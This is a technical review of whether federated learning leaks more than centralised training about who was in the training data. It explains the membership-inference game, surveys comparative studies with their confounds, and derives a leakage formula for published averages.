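# Why federated learning can leak more about training membership than centralised learning

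## Federated training, membership inference and the claim to be explained

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several parties hold and do not want to hand over. Each party, or client, trains on its own records and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results into a shared model and sends that back. The clients may be thousands of phones or a handful of institutions. When they are data centres or hospitals, there are usually five to ten, according to *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2024).

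In centralised training, one organisation collects all the records and trains on them in one place. Federated training is more private in one respect, because nobody has to build a central store of records. But each client sends messages computed from its records, and someone who reads those messages can sometimes work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

### One round of federated averaging

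The standard procedure is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Take four hospitals that want a shared model for reading chest scans. Hospital A holds 4,000 patient records, B 3,000, C 2,000 and D 1,000, which makes 10,000 in all. One round runs like this:

1. The server sends every hospital the current global model, a long list of numbers (the parameters) written $w_t$.
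2. Each hospital trains its own copy. It cuts its records into small batches and computes a gradient for each batch, which shows how to change every parameter so that the model's error, or loss, on that batch falls. It then takes a small step in that direction. With batches of 50 and five passes through the data, A takes 400 steps and D takes 100. The result is the hospital's local model.
3. Each hospital sends the server its local model, or the difference between that and $w_t$. Either form counts as its update.
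4. The server averages the local models, weighting each by the size of its dataset, and the average becomes the next global model.

In symbols, with $n_k$ for the number of records at client $k$, $n$ for the total and $w_{t+1}^{k}$ for that client's local model,

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}.$$

One parameter starts the round at 1.00, and the four hospitals send back 1.20, 0.90, 1.10 and 0.60. The new global value is 0.4 × 1.20 + 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 1.10 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 1.03. Training on D's data lowered the parameter by 0.40. That drop is visible to anyone who reads D's message, but the global models show only a rise of 0.03.

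When the clients are phones, the server picks a random fraction of them for each round and averages only their models. In a limiting case, which McMahan and colleagues call FedSGD, each client takes one step per round on all its data. The weighted average of these steps is exactly the step that gradient descent would take on the pooled records. FedAvg differs from central training because the hospitals take many steps on their own data before the server averages their models.

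McMahan and colleagues argued that this arrangement helps privacy because an update can never hold more information than the raw records, will generally hold much less, and need not be stored once the server has used it. These points are true, but they compare an update with the raw data, whereas the comparison at issue here is with the finished model that a centralised developer would release. They also acknowledged that with some simple text models the non-zero entries of a gradient reveal which words a user has typed. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, states that the baseline procedure carries no formal guarantee of privacy.

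### Membership as a guessing game

Membership inference means deciding whether a record the attacker already has was in a model's training set. Membership alone can reveal sensitive information. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, give the example of a cancer model. Someone who learns that a patient's record helped to train it may infer that the patient has cancer.

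Researchers define the task as a game. The version here follows *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) and *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021), whose definitions differ only in details.

1. A referee draws a training set from some population and trains a model on it.
2. The referee flips a coin out of sight. On heads, the referee picks a record from the training set (a member); on tails, a fresh record from the same population (a non-member).
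3. The attacker receives the record and some form of access to the model, and may also know what the population looks like.
4. The attacker guesses heads or tails.

Members and non-members come from the same population, so an attacker who ignores the model can only guess. Yeom and colleagues designed the game this way so that any success beyond guessing measures what the model leaks, not what the attacker already knew.

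Accuracy is the share of rounds of this game that the attacker wins, and random guessing wins 50%. The true positive rate is the share of members that the attacker calls members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it calls members. Membership advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which equals twice the accuracy minus one. It runs from 0 for guessing to 1 for an attacker that is always right.

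These averages can be badly misleading. Suppose one test flags 700 of 1,000 members and 500 of 1,000 non-members, while a second flags 200 of the members and none of the non-members. Both have an accuracy of 60% and an advantage of 0.2. Yet everyone the second test flags is a member, while five in twelve of the people the first test flags are not. The first test does even worse outside the game, where members are rare. Among 100,000 patients of whom 1,000 are members, it would flag about 50,200 people, and 1.4% of them would be members.

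A membership test on a real model can beat chance overall and still hardly ever identify members reliably. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They then ran the simplest membership test, which calls a record a member if the model's loss on it is low. Low loss is a hint of membership because training pushes down the loss on members. The test had an accuracy of 60%, but among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Its overall accuracy came from recognising non-members, which made up all of the 1% of pictures with the highest loss.

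Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the false positive rate at a very low level, such as 0.1%, and measuring what share of members the test still finds. The loss test found 0%. Many papers instead report the area under the curve, or AUC, which summarises the trade-off between true and false positives over every possible threshold, with 0.5 for guessing. AUC has the same problem as accuracy. A hypothetical test that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and can only guess about everyone else has an AUC of about 0.51, lower than that of the useless loss test. The stricter measure has since become a convention, and *LeakBoost* (2026), which presents a newer attack, treats AUC as supplementary. Studies of federated learning have been slower to adopt the stricter measure, and Bai and colleagues complain that these studies mostly report accuracy, precision and recall.

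The choice of test matters as much as the choice of metric. Carlini and colleagues built a stronger test by training many "shadow models", some with the record in question and some without it, and checking which group's losses on that record were closer to the target model's. At low false positive rates, it found about ten times as many members as earlier tests. A weak test's failure to find members is therefore poor evidence that a model leaks nothing, and a difference between federated and centralised results may come from the tests rather than the training.

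### Who can observe what

The game does not specify what kind of "access to the model" the attacker has, and federated learning allows many kinds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* classifies attackers by their position in the system, and Bai and colleagues add an eavesdropper on the network.

| Observer | What they can see | What they can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Each client's update in every round, and every global model | The global model that clients receive |
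| Client | The global model in each round it joins, plus its own data and updates | Its own data and update |
| Eavesdropper | The updates, the global models or both, depending on the link | Nothing |
| Outsider with the parameters | The final model in full | Nothing |
| Outsider with queries only | The final model's outputs | Nothing |

The last row is black-box access. The row above it is white-box access, where a person who holds the parameters can compute gradients and the model's intermediate results for any record. Servers and clients also have white-box access, and to more than one version of the model. Internal exposure is what an insider sees beyond the finished model's outputs (parameters, updates, earlier versions). A passive attacker follows the protocol and only watches, while an active one also changes what it sends.

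A client sees less than the server, but it can still learn about the other clients' updates. Hospital A knows its own local model and, if it also knows the averaging weights, can subtract its share from the average. In the example above, that leaves 1.03 − 0.48 = 0.55, the combined contribution of B, C and D. If there were only two hospitals, the subtraction would give A the other's update exactly.

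"In the training set" is also ambiguous when there are four training sets. Bai and colleagues distinguish record-level attacks, which try to determine whether a record was in anybody's data, from source-level attacks, which try to determine whose data it was in. Source-level attacks can do more harm. If several hospitals train a model for diagnosing COVID-19, for example, knowing which hospital held a patient's record suggests where the patient lives.

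The comparison with centralised training depends heavily on which rows one compares. Bai and colleagues describe the typical attacker of a centralised model as a customer who sees its outputs after release, and the typical federated attacker as an insider who watches the training. This describes the literature fairly, but a company that trains centrally can also publish its model's parameters, which gives outsiders white-box access. Only the individual updates and the series of intermediate models are peculiar to the federated case, and a centralised developer could choose to publish the intermediate models too.

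### Overfitting and clients that differ

A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on new data. The usual measure is the generalisation gap, the average loss on new records minus the average loss on training records. A model with an average loss of 0.6 on new patients and 0.1 on its training patients has a gap of 0.5. The loss test from the previous pages relies on this difference. Yeom and colleagues showed that overfitting is sufficient but not necessary for membership inference.

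Small datasets are easier to overfit, and a client's dataset is only a slice of the whole. The slices also tend to differ. If somebody shuffled the 10,000 patients and dealt them out at random, each hospital's data would be a fair sample of the total, the case that statisticians call IID (independent and identically distributed). Real hospitals do not get their patients that way, and the result is non-IID data. Jimenez G., Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning*, test several kinds, of which three come up constantly:

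- **Label skew:** the clients have different mixes of answers. Hospital D might be a cancer centre where most scans show tumours.
- **Feature skew:** the inputs themselves differ, as when two hospitals use different scanners or two people write the same word in different hands.
- **Quantity skew:** some clients hold far more data than others, like A's 4,000 records against D's 1,000.

They add a fourth, spatiotemporal skew, for data that shift with place or time.

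Some datasets have natural divisions. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, list handwriting sorted by writer and tweets sorted by user. Most popular benchmarks have no such divisions, so experimenters must split them artificially. To create label skew, they usually draw each client's label shares, which add up to 100%, at random from a Dirichlet distribution. The concentration parameter α sets how uneven the shares are. All clients get the same mix of labels as α grows very large, and each client ends up with a single class as α approaches zero. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, used this method to divide CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with 500 images each.

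Jimenez G. and colleagues split the same dataset among 30 clients and measured the difference between the clients' label mixes with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no label in common. The distance was 0.0 at α = 1,000 and 0.9 at α = 0.03, where some clients had no examples of some classes.

Values of α from different papers are not always comparable, because the formulas differ. Hsu and colleagues multiply α by each class's share of the population, which is one tenth for ten equal classes. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) gives every class the full α, and uses α = 0.5 to represent severe differences between clients. With ten equal classes, that is equivalent to α = 5 in Hsu and colleagues' formula.

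Dividing data by label often gives clients different amounts of data as well as different label mixes, both of which affect leakage. *Non-IID data in Federated Learning* (2024), a survey, found that 60.3% of the papers it reviewed on label skew did not mention quantity skew, the difference in dataset size. If the clients with unusual label mixes also have the least data, an experimenter may blame the labels for leakage that comes from small datasets. Hsu and colleagues avoided this by giving every client 500 images.

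The other feature is that the game requires members and non-members to come from the same population. Suppose hospital D treats only children and the experimenter takes the non-members from the other hospitals' adult patients. A test could then score 100% using only the patient's age, without consulting the model. That would be a source-level success of a sort, but it would not measure what training leaked.

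### Two defences that change what an observer sees

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), each pair of clients agrees on random masks that cancel in the sum, so any single message looks like noise. The protocol hides hospital D's update from the server but, as Bai and colleagues point out, does not protect against a client, which receives the global model anyway.

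Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record, or in a stricter version one client's entire dataset, can change what a training procedure releases. For any two datasets that differ only in that contribution, the probability of any given set of results under one is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its probability under the other, plus a small allowance δ. Trainers usually achieve this by clipping contributions to a maximum size and adding random noise. A small ε gives a strong guarantee (at ε = 0.1 the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.11). *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) describes a federated genomics exercise, run by the US standards agency NIST, whose "low privacy" tier used ε = 200. At that value the factor has 87 digits and the guarantee is meaningless, although the noise can still hinder an attacker.

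### The claim

Bai and colleagues include the subject of this report in the list of open problems that ends their survey. They write that there is considerable evidence that overfitting helps the attacker when models are centralised and access is black-box. For federated models under white-box access, they name other causes: "internal exposure, non-IID training samples, and cooperative learning offer adversaries more opportunities". They credit this observation to a 2019 study by Nasr and colleagues, which measured attacks by servers and clients, and say that analysis of the reasons is still inadequate.

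Later papers have repeated parts of the claim. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, state that non-IID data amplifies the risk of membership inference. *CSVAR* (2025), which proposes a defence for image data, traces the leak to overfitting on small, non-IID local datasets and reports an AUC that rises from near 0.5 for moderately trained models to 0.70 for heavily overfitted ones. These figures compare two degrees of training and do not show how either would compare with a centralised model.

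The claim bundles together two questions: whether federated training leaks more, and if so, why.

A server that holds the finished model can ignore the updates and run any test an outsider could, so its best test on a given training run cannot be worse than the outsider's. This answers only part of the first question, because it compares two observers of one federated model. Whether the federated model leaks more than a centralised one would to the *same* observer could go either way. FedAvg lets hospital D's copy fit 1,000 records closely, which should expose D's patients to anyone who sees that copy. It then gives the copy a weight of one tenth in the average, which may hide those patients from anyone who sees only the averaged model. A fair test needs the same records, access and metric on both sides, and preferably models of similar accuracy, since a badly trained model may leak little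 because it has learned little.

FedSGD helps with the second question. If every client takes part and the starting point and learning rate are the same, it produces the same final model as gradient descent on the pooled data, apart from rounding. An outsider who sees only that model learns the same from either, so any extra leakage must come from what insiders saw during training. Ordinary FedAvg doesn't separate the causes so cleanly, because moving from a central database to the four hospitals shrinks the datasets, skews them, exposes the updates and changes the path of training, all at once. To attribute the difference to any one of these changes, an experimenter has to keep the others fixed. For instance, they could assign the 10,000 patients to hospitals at random, keeping the hospitals' sizes the same, and test whether hospital D's patients are still the easiest to identify.

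## How federated and centralised leakage compare when measured

Several research teams have compared attacks on federated and centralised models, with mixed results. Federated training tended to leak more when the attacker read a client's model just after the client trained it. It often leaked no more, and sometimes less, when the attacker saw only the combined model. Most of these experiments changed several things at once, so they are better evidence that a difference exists than of what causes it.

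### The study behind the claim

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr ran the experiments that Bai and colleagues cite for the claim, and reported them in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (circulated in 2018, presented at a conference in 2019). They used three datasets: CIFAR100, 60,000 small photographs in 100 classes; Texas100, hospital discharge records; and Purchase100, shopping histories. For the photographs they attacked three image-recognition networks, AlexNet, ResNet and DenseNet, but their federated experiments covered only AlexNet and DenseNet.

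Their attacker already knows half of the training records. It trains a neural network to distinguish these from non-members using the target model's outputs, loss and gradients for each record. It then classifies other records, half of which are members.

In the federated version, four clients trained together and sent their models to the server after every pass through their data. The server attacked each client separately, and the paper gives the average. A client attacked the other three together. The table compares the accuracy of these passive attackers with that of a white-box attacker who holds one finished "stand-alone" model.

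| Target model | Stand-alone model | Federated: server | Federated: client |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100, AlexNet | 75.1% | 85.1% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR100, DenseNet | 74.3% | 79.2% | 72.2% |
| Texas100 | 68.3% | 66.4% | 62.4% |
| Purchase100 | 73.4% | 72.4% | 65.8% |

The server did better than the stand-alone attacker on the two image models, by 10.0 and 4.9 points, and slightly worse on the other two. The client did worse on all four. Nasr and colleagues attribute the server's two worse results to averaging, which reduces each party's influence on the model. Federated training therefore leaked more in two of the eight comparisons with a white-box attacker in the study behind the claim.

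The result depends on the baseline. If the stand-alone attacker sees only the model's outputs, the server outperforms it on all four models, by 3.4 to 11.5 points. Many people have this comparison in mind, between an insider in a federation and a customer of a centralised company, but the two attackers differ in their access as well as in the models they attack.

Even the white-box comparison used different amounts of training data. The stand-alone models trained on 50,000 photographs (CIFAR100), 10,000 hospital records (Texas100) or 20,000 shopping histories (Purchase100), whereas each federated client had 30,000, 8,000 or 10,000. Small datasets are easier to overfit, which would help an attacking server. For an attacking client, the imbalance is reversed on Texas100 and Purchase100, because the four clients together held 32,000 and 40,000 records, more than the stand-alone models had. Four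 clients with 30,000 different photographs each would need 120,000, more than CIFAR100 contains, so in the client's attack their datasets overlapped, and a photograph that several clients held could influence the average several times.

The models also came from different sources. Nasr and colleagues trained the federated models themselves but took the stand-alone CIFAR100 models from a public repository, whose maintainers had tuned them for accuracy on new pictures. This difference probably matters less than it seems. In another experiment, they trained AlexNet and DenseNet on 30,000 photographs, then on another 20,000, and gave the attacker both versions of each. The attacker recognised the first 30,000 with an accuracy of 75.4% for AlexNet and 74.6% for DenseNet, almost the same as for the repository models. The later training may have weakened some traces of the first batch, but nothing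 in these results suggests that the repository models were unusually hard to attack.

The attacker's training data differed too, with 25,000 known members in the stand-alone case and 15,000 in the federated one. In the paper's results for the stand-alone AlexNet, cutting the number from 25,000 to 15,000 lowered the attack's accuracy from 75.1% to 74.8%.

The stand-alone attacker also saw only the finished model, whereas the federated attackers saw five versions. For CIFAR100, these came from the 100th, 150th, 200th, 250th and 300th training passes, and late versions revealed far more than early ones. In addition, the server saw each client's model before averaging. The study did not test an attacker who saw a centralised model at five points in its training, so the ten-point gain on AlexNet could come from seeing several versions, seeing each client's model separately, or both.

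Small differences in the table deserve little weight. For a passive client attacking AlexNet in a group of four, the paper reports 73.1% in its main results but 76.7% in a separate test of group size. The stand-alone result falls between the two.

The study also cannot support the part of the claim about non-IID data, because Nasr and colleagues gave every client the same number of records, drawn uniformly at random, so the clients' data did not differ systematically. *Federated Learning in Edge Computing*, a survey from February 2026, lists such differences as a cause. That may be right, but it needs evidence from other experiments.

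### A model passed from node to node

Pustozerova and Mayer's *Information Leaks in Federated Learning*, a paper for a workshop at the NDSS security conference in February 2020, includes a centralised baseline on the same kind of data. It studies sequential federated training, in which one client, or node, trains the model and passes it to the next to train further. The model goes round the circle of clients several times, without any averaging.

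Pustozerova and Mayer divided 10,000 shopping records at random and equally among 3, 10 or 15 nodes, giving each node 3,333, 1,000 or 666 records. A small neural network was trained to sort customers into 10, 20, 50 or 100 groups. Each node trained it for 100 or 200 passes before sending it to the next, and the model went around the circle of nodes five times. The attacker was a participant who followed the protocol and used only the model's outputs. Pustozerova and Mayer trained ten shadow models on other shopping records, and the attacker used these to learn how to recognise training members.

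The table gives the attack's accuracy with 15 nodes. The middle column gives the result for an attacker who has only the finished model and wants to know whether any node held a given record. The last column gives the best reported result for an insider who receives the model right after the attacked node has trained it.

| Customer groups | Centralised model | Finished sequential model (200 passes per node) | Right after the attacked node trained |
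|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61.4% | 61.5% | 69% |
| 50 | 72.8% | 71.4% | 87% |
| 100 | 77.1% | 69.1% | 92% |

Sequential training clearly leaked more to the insider than centralised training did. The insider's attack reached about 80% with three nodes and 50 groups, and 88% with ten nodes and 100 groups. The insider's advantage faded as other nodes trained the model on their own records. There was little sign of extra leakage to the outsider with the finished model. The outsider's attack beat the centralised baseline in five of the 24 combinations of nodes, groups and passes, all with 10 or 20 groups, and by less than three points.

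The insider needed only a copy of the model at the right moment, not its gradients. The result therefore applies better to a FedAvg server, which receives each local model, than to a FedAvg client, which receives only the average.

The comparison also mixes several causes of leakage. Moving from one database to 15 nodes cut the data used in each stage of training from 10,000 records to 666. A node that trained for 200 passes in each of five rounds went over its records 1,000 times, but Pustozerova and Mayer do not say how many passes the centralised model made. The 92% result came from a model whose accuracy on new customers was 10% lower than the centralised model's. Some of the extra leakage may come from training too long on too little data.

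### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have mostly attacked the finished or combined model, and they tend to favour federated training.

*Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues, 2025) compared federated and centralised training of large language models. The researchers mixed real clinical notes into three different sets of medical questions and answers. In the federated version, three clients each held one set, while in the centralised version, one party trained on all three. The researchers then gave each model the beginning of a passage from the notes and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) exactly.

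The federated models generally reproduced less of their training data than the centralised ones, both with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's parameters, and with LoRA, which trains a small set of added ones. The exception was Meta's Llama 2 7B, which memorised slightly more in the federated version. Bossy and colleagues suggest this is because they tuned a separate learning rate for each client but used a single rate for the centralised model. The same difference affects their other comparisons, so the federated and centralised setups are close to matched, but not quite.

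Memorisation of this kind is also narrower than membership leakage. A model that reproduces a patient's notes reveals that they were in its training data, but a model can also respond differently to records it was trained on without being able to reproduce them.

*Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion by comparing two attacks on federated models. One of four clients could extract training text from the shared language model, and it extracted about 10% more by comparing successive versions of the model. These results show that federated training does not prevent leakage, but they do not show that training the same model centrally would have leaked less.

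*A federated learning-based privacy-preserving image processing framework for brain tumor detection*, a 2025 study of CT scans, reports a much larger difference, with an attack accuracy of 0.87 for centralised training and 0.54 for federated training. Its measure of "data exposure risk" counts the raw data that crosses the network, which is 100% for centralised training and 0% for federated training. This leaves out the information in the model updates, which is the main thing an insider would use. The two accuracies are hard to interpret without knowing whether both attackers had the same access and whether both models fitted their data equally well.

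The broadest recent comparison uses tabular data, the rows and columns in which hospitals, banks and governments keep most of their records. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Pêra, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) used nine datasets, ranging from 318 gallstone patients to 48,446 shoppers. They trained models centrally and then with three clients, who received equal shares of the same training data. They then tested six attacks by an outsider who saw only the finished model's outputs. Two of the attacks were versions of LiRA, Carlini and colleagues' shadow-model test.

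Most of the attacks on the federated models performed close to guessing. Pêra and colleagues conclude that federated training can improve a model's accuracy while keeping leakage low in some settings. However, the centralised models also leaked little. Averaged over six types of centralised model, the online version of LiRA had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.59, depending on the dataset, where 0.5 is guessing. With so little leakage to reduce, the experiment provides little evidence about which kind of training leaks more.

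Another problem is that the federated neural network overfitted less than the centralised one, which had the same architecture. On all nine datasets, the federated network had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. On a dataset of school pupils, for example, the centralised network scored 79.4% on its training records and 55.6% on new ones, while the federated network scored 55.1% and 54.3%. The federated network was about as accurate on new records but had hardly overfitted. Stopping the centralised training earlier might have had the same effect.

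With XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, federated training reduced the attacks' success but also made some of the models much less accurate. Accuracy on new records fell from 83.6% to 31.2% on the shopping data and from 58.7% to 20.4% on a dataset of locations. This loss of accuracy may explain the lower leakage.

These results look milder than those of Nasr and colleagues, who also used tables of hospital and shopping records. But their datasets, Texas100 and Purchase100, have 100 classes each, whereas the nine datasets here have between 2 and 30. Pustozerova and Mayer found that attacks also succeeded more often with more classes within a single dataset. The success rate against their centralised model rose from 61.4% with 10 customer groups to 77.1% with 100.

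### The closest thing to a matched experiment

An older study, *Understanding Unintended Memorization in Federated Learning* (2020), came closer to changing one thing at a time. Thakkar, Ramaswamy and colleagues at Google trained a small model to predict the next word in posts from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. They varied the grouping of the data and the training method separately. The data were either grouped by user, as they would be on people's phones, or shuffled so that every group was a fair sample of the whole. The training method was either FedAvg or ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes a step after each small batch of records.

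To measure leakage, they planted 90 "canaries" in the data, each a phrase of five randomly chosen words. After training, they gave the model a canary's first word and compared the probability of the other four with that of two million random alternatives. A canary counted as memorised if its last four words were the most probable. A phrase that was never in the data would have roughly a one in two million chance of ranking first, so this works like a membership test with a tiny false positive rate.

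The table gives the number of memorised canaries for the largest batches tested, for which both methods made about 100 passes through the data.

| Training method | Shuffled data | Data grouped by user |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 53 of 90 | 51 of 90 |
| FedAvg | 65 of 90 | 26 of 90 |

The top left cell is ordinary centralised training and the bottom right is ordinary federated training, so in the usual comparison federated training halved the number, from 53 to 26. That comparison does not show that FedAvg reduced memorisation only when the data was grouped. FedAvg lowered the number from 51 to 26 on grouped data but raised it from 53 to 65 on shuffled data.

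The models were also about equally accurate, predicting the next word correctly between 23.7% and 24.6% of the time across all settings. This makes it unlikely that the federated model leaked less because it had learned less.

The experiment's results may not hold for an ordinary record that appears once, because the canaries were strange phrases that appeared between 13 and about 24,500 times. Thakkar and colleagues also tested only the finished model, and an insider who read each phone's update could have had a quite different result.

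### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

A fair comparison needs more than the same records and the same architecture. *Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks for Privacy Measurement in Federated Learning* (2026), a study of aerial photographs, has a good design for this. The researchers split the data at random into members and non-members 32 times. For each split, they trained one model centrally on all the members and another by federated learning, with the same members divided equally among clients. They kept the random seed, learning rate and batch size the same. When they attacked a model with LiRA, they used the other 31 models trained the same way as shadow models, from which the attacker learned to recognise members.

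The amount of training is harder to match. In the four-hospital example, five passes in batches of 50 take 400 steps at A, 300 at B, 200 at C and 100 at D. A centralised model takes 1,000 consecutive steps to make five passes through the same 10,000 records. If every step moved a model equally far in the same direction, the weighted average of the hospitals' models would move only as far as one model does in 300 steps. Both arrangements use each record five times, but the centralised model has more opportunity to fit the records. Experimenters should therefore compare the models twice, once after the same number of passes and once when they perform equally well on new patients.

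*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA loses much of its apparent strength when developers use standard methods to prevent overfitting, which did not reduce the models' accuracy. Comparing a well-regularised federated model with an overfitted centralised one would therefore mostly measure the difference in overfitting. The same study found that the records LiRA flags at very low false positive rates change considerably from one run to the next, although its overall ranking of records is more stable, so a comparison needs more than one training run of each model.

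For the hospitals, a matched experiment could go like this:

1. Take 20,000 patients, choose 10,000 at random as members and keep the rest as non-members. Repeat the draw many times.
2. For each draw, train one model centrally and one with FedAvg, from the same starting parameters and with the same measures against overfitting. Deal the members out to the hospitals at random.
3. Save both models at several points during training.
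4. Attack both with the same access: first the finished model's outputs, then its parameters, then the whole series of saved models. Give the attacker the same prior knowledge each time.
5. Attack the hospitals' local models, which have no centralised counterpart.
6. Set the attacker's thresholds on shadow models, separately for each kind of training, and report how many members it finds at a false positive rate of 0.1%, with the variation between runs.
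7. Repeat the federated training with different mixes of patients at each hospital, but keep the hospitals' sizes the same.

Comparing the two finished models in step 4 would show how the training method affects leakage. The saved series would show how much an attacker gains from watching the model over time, and step 5 would add the effect of seeing each hospital separately. For the AlexNet result of Nasr and colleagues, this would mean saving a centralised model at the same five points and attacking it the same way. If that attack also reached 85%, the ten-point gain would be due to the repeated views, and a centralised developer who published those five versions would expose the training data just as much.

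## Overfitting on small local datasets

Hospital D has 1,000 patients, and the four hospitals together have 10,000. Each of D's patients is a thousandth of D's data but only a ten-thousandth of the pool, so each should have more influence on a calculation using D's records than on the same calculation using the pool. For a plain average, a formula gives the exact size of this effect. Trained models are harder to analyse, but most of the evidence similarly suggests that small datasets are easier to overfit and that overfitting helps the attacker.

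### What an average gives away

Suppose each patient's record is a list of measurements, and a hospital publishes only the average of each measurement across patients. An attacker who has one patient's measurements wants to know whether that patient was included in the averages. Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, worked out how well the best possible attacker can do. Their version of the membership game fixes the target record in advance. If the coin lands heads, the referee replaces one of $n$ randomly drawn records with the target. The attacker sees the average of the $n$ records and knows the population's mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for every measurement $j$.

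Swapping in a record $z$ shifts the average of measurement $j$ by about $(z_j-\mu_j)/n$. That average also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of $\sigma_j/\sqrt{n}$, depending on who the other patients are. The shift is therefore $(z_j-\mu_j)/(\sigma_j\sqrt{n})$ standard deviations. If the measurements are independent, the attacker can combine them by adding up the squares:

$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \frac{(z_j-\mu_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2}.$$

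Azize and Basu call $m$ the record's leakage score. The sum is the record's squared distance from the population mean, with each measurement expressed in standard deviations. Unusual patients have high scores, and averaging over more patients lowers everyone's score.

The best test divides the probability of the published average if the target record is in the data by its probability if the record is not. Azize and Basu proved that, when there are many records and many measurements, the logarithm of this ratio follows a normal distribution with variance $m$. Its mean is $m/2$ for a member and $-m/2$ for a non-member, so the two means are $\sqrt{m}$ standard deviations apart, which matches the simpler calculation above.

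The attacker does best by guessing "member" whenever the logarithm is positive. Zero lies $\sqrt{m}/2$ standard deviations from either mean, so the guess is right with probability

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{m}}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $x$.

Each measurement adds 1 on average to a randomly chosen patient's squared distance, so a typical patient with 1,000 measurements has a squared distance of 1,000. The table applies the formula to the hospitals for a typical patient and for an unusual one whose squared distance is 4,000. The figures are calculated from the formula, not taken from Azize and Basu's experiments. The last column gives the share of members that the best test finds at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

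| Published average | Patient | Leakage score | Best accuracy | Members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D's 1,000 patients | Typical | 1 | 69.1% | 1.8% |
| A's 4,000 patients | Typical | 0.25 | 59.9% | 0.5% |
| All 10,000 patients | Typical | 0.1 | 56.3% | 0.3% |
| D's 1,000 patients | Unusual | 4 | 84.1% | 13.8% |
| All 10,000 patients | Unusual | 0.4 | 62.4% | 0.7% |

If the hospitals sent their averages to a server that weighted them by size, as in FedAvg, the result would be the average over all 10,000 patients. A server that reads D's message can identify a typical patient of D's with 69.1% accuracy, while someone who sees only the combined average can do so with at most 56.3% accuracy. The same would be true with ten clients of 1,000 records each. Averaging protects unusual patients less well. Even in the combined average, the unusual patient is easier to identify than a typical patient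 in hospital A's own average.

The attack can still work with an inexact copy of the record. Suppose the attacker has an old version of the unusual patient's file, whose deviations from the population mean correlate at 0.8 with the current ones. By another of Azize and Basu's formulas, using the old file multiplies $\sqrt{m}$ by 0.8, which lowers the accuracy against D's average only from 84.1% to 78.8%.

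The formula depends on strong assumptions, including that the measurements are independent and that the attacker knows the population's mean and spread. If the 1,000 measurements were all copies of one blood test, they would contain only one number's worth of information, and the formula would greatly overstate the leak. An attacker who has to estimate the mean and spread from other patients will also do worse than the formula predicts. When the assumptions hold, the formula is accurate. Azize and Basu simulated averages of 1,000 records with 5,000 independent yes-or-no features, and even for the record that was hardest to detect, the attack's true and false positive rates closely followed the predicted curve. But the formula covers a single release, and a federated server receives a new update every round.

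### From averages to trained models

Each training step moves a model's parameters by the average gradient of a batch. Azize and Basu point out that their analysis of averages therefore also applies to a single step, with each record's gradient in place of the record. There is no comparable formula for a full training run, which has thousands of steps that depend on one another, so researchers usually use the generalisation gap instead.

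Yeom and colleagues proved a direct link between this gap and membership inference. Their attack assumes only that the loss has a maximum value, $B$. The attacker computes the model's loss on a record and guesses "non-member" with probability loss/$B$ and "member" otherwise, so a lower loss makes a "member" guess more likely.

Write $L_{\text{train}}$ for the model's average loss on its training records and $L_{\text{new}}$ for its average loss on new ones. The attacker calls a share $1 - L_{\text{train}}/B$ of the members "members", which is the true positive rate. The false positive rate is $1 - L_{\text{new}}/B$. Subtracting one from the other gives the membership advantage:

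$$\text{advantage} = \frac{L_{\text{new}} - L_{\text{train}}}{B}.$$

The membership inference attack's advantage is the generalisation gap divided by the maximum possible loss. With a gap of 0.5 and a maximum loss of 5, the advantage is 0.1 and the attack's accuracy is 55%.

The attack is even simpler if the loss is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one. The attacker then guesses "member" whenever the model classifies the record correctly, and the advantage is the model's accuracy on training records minus its accuracy on new ones. On Pêra and colleagues' data on school pupils, this attack has an advantage of about 0.24 against the centralised network and less than 0.01 against the federated one.

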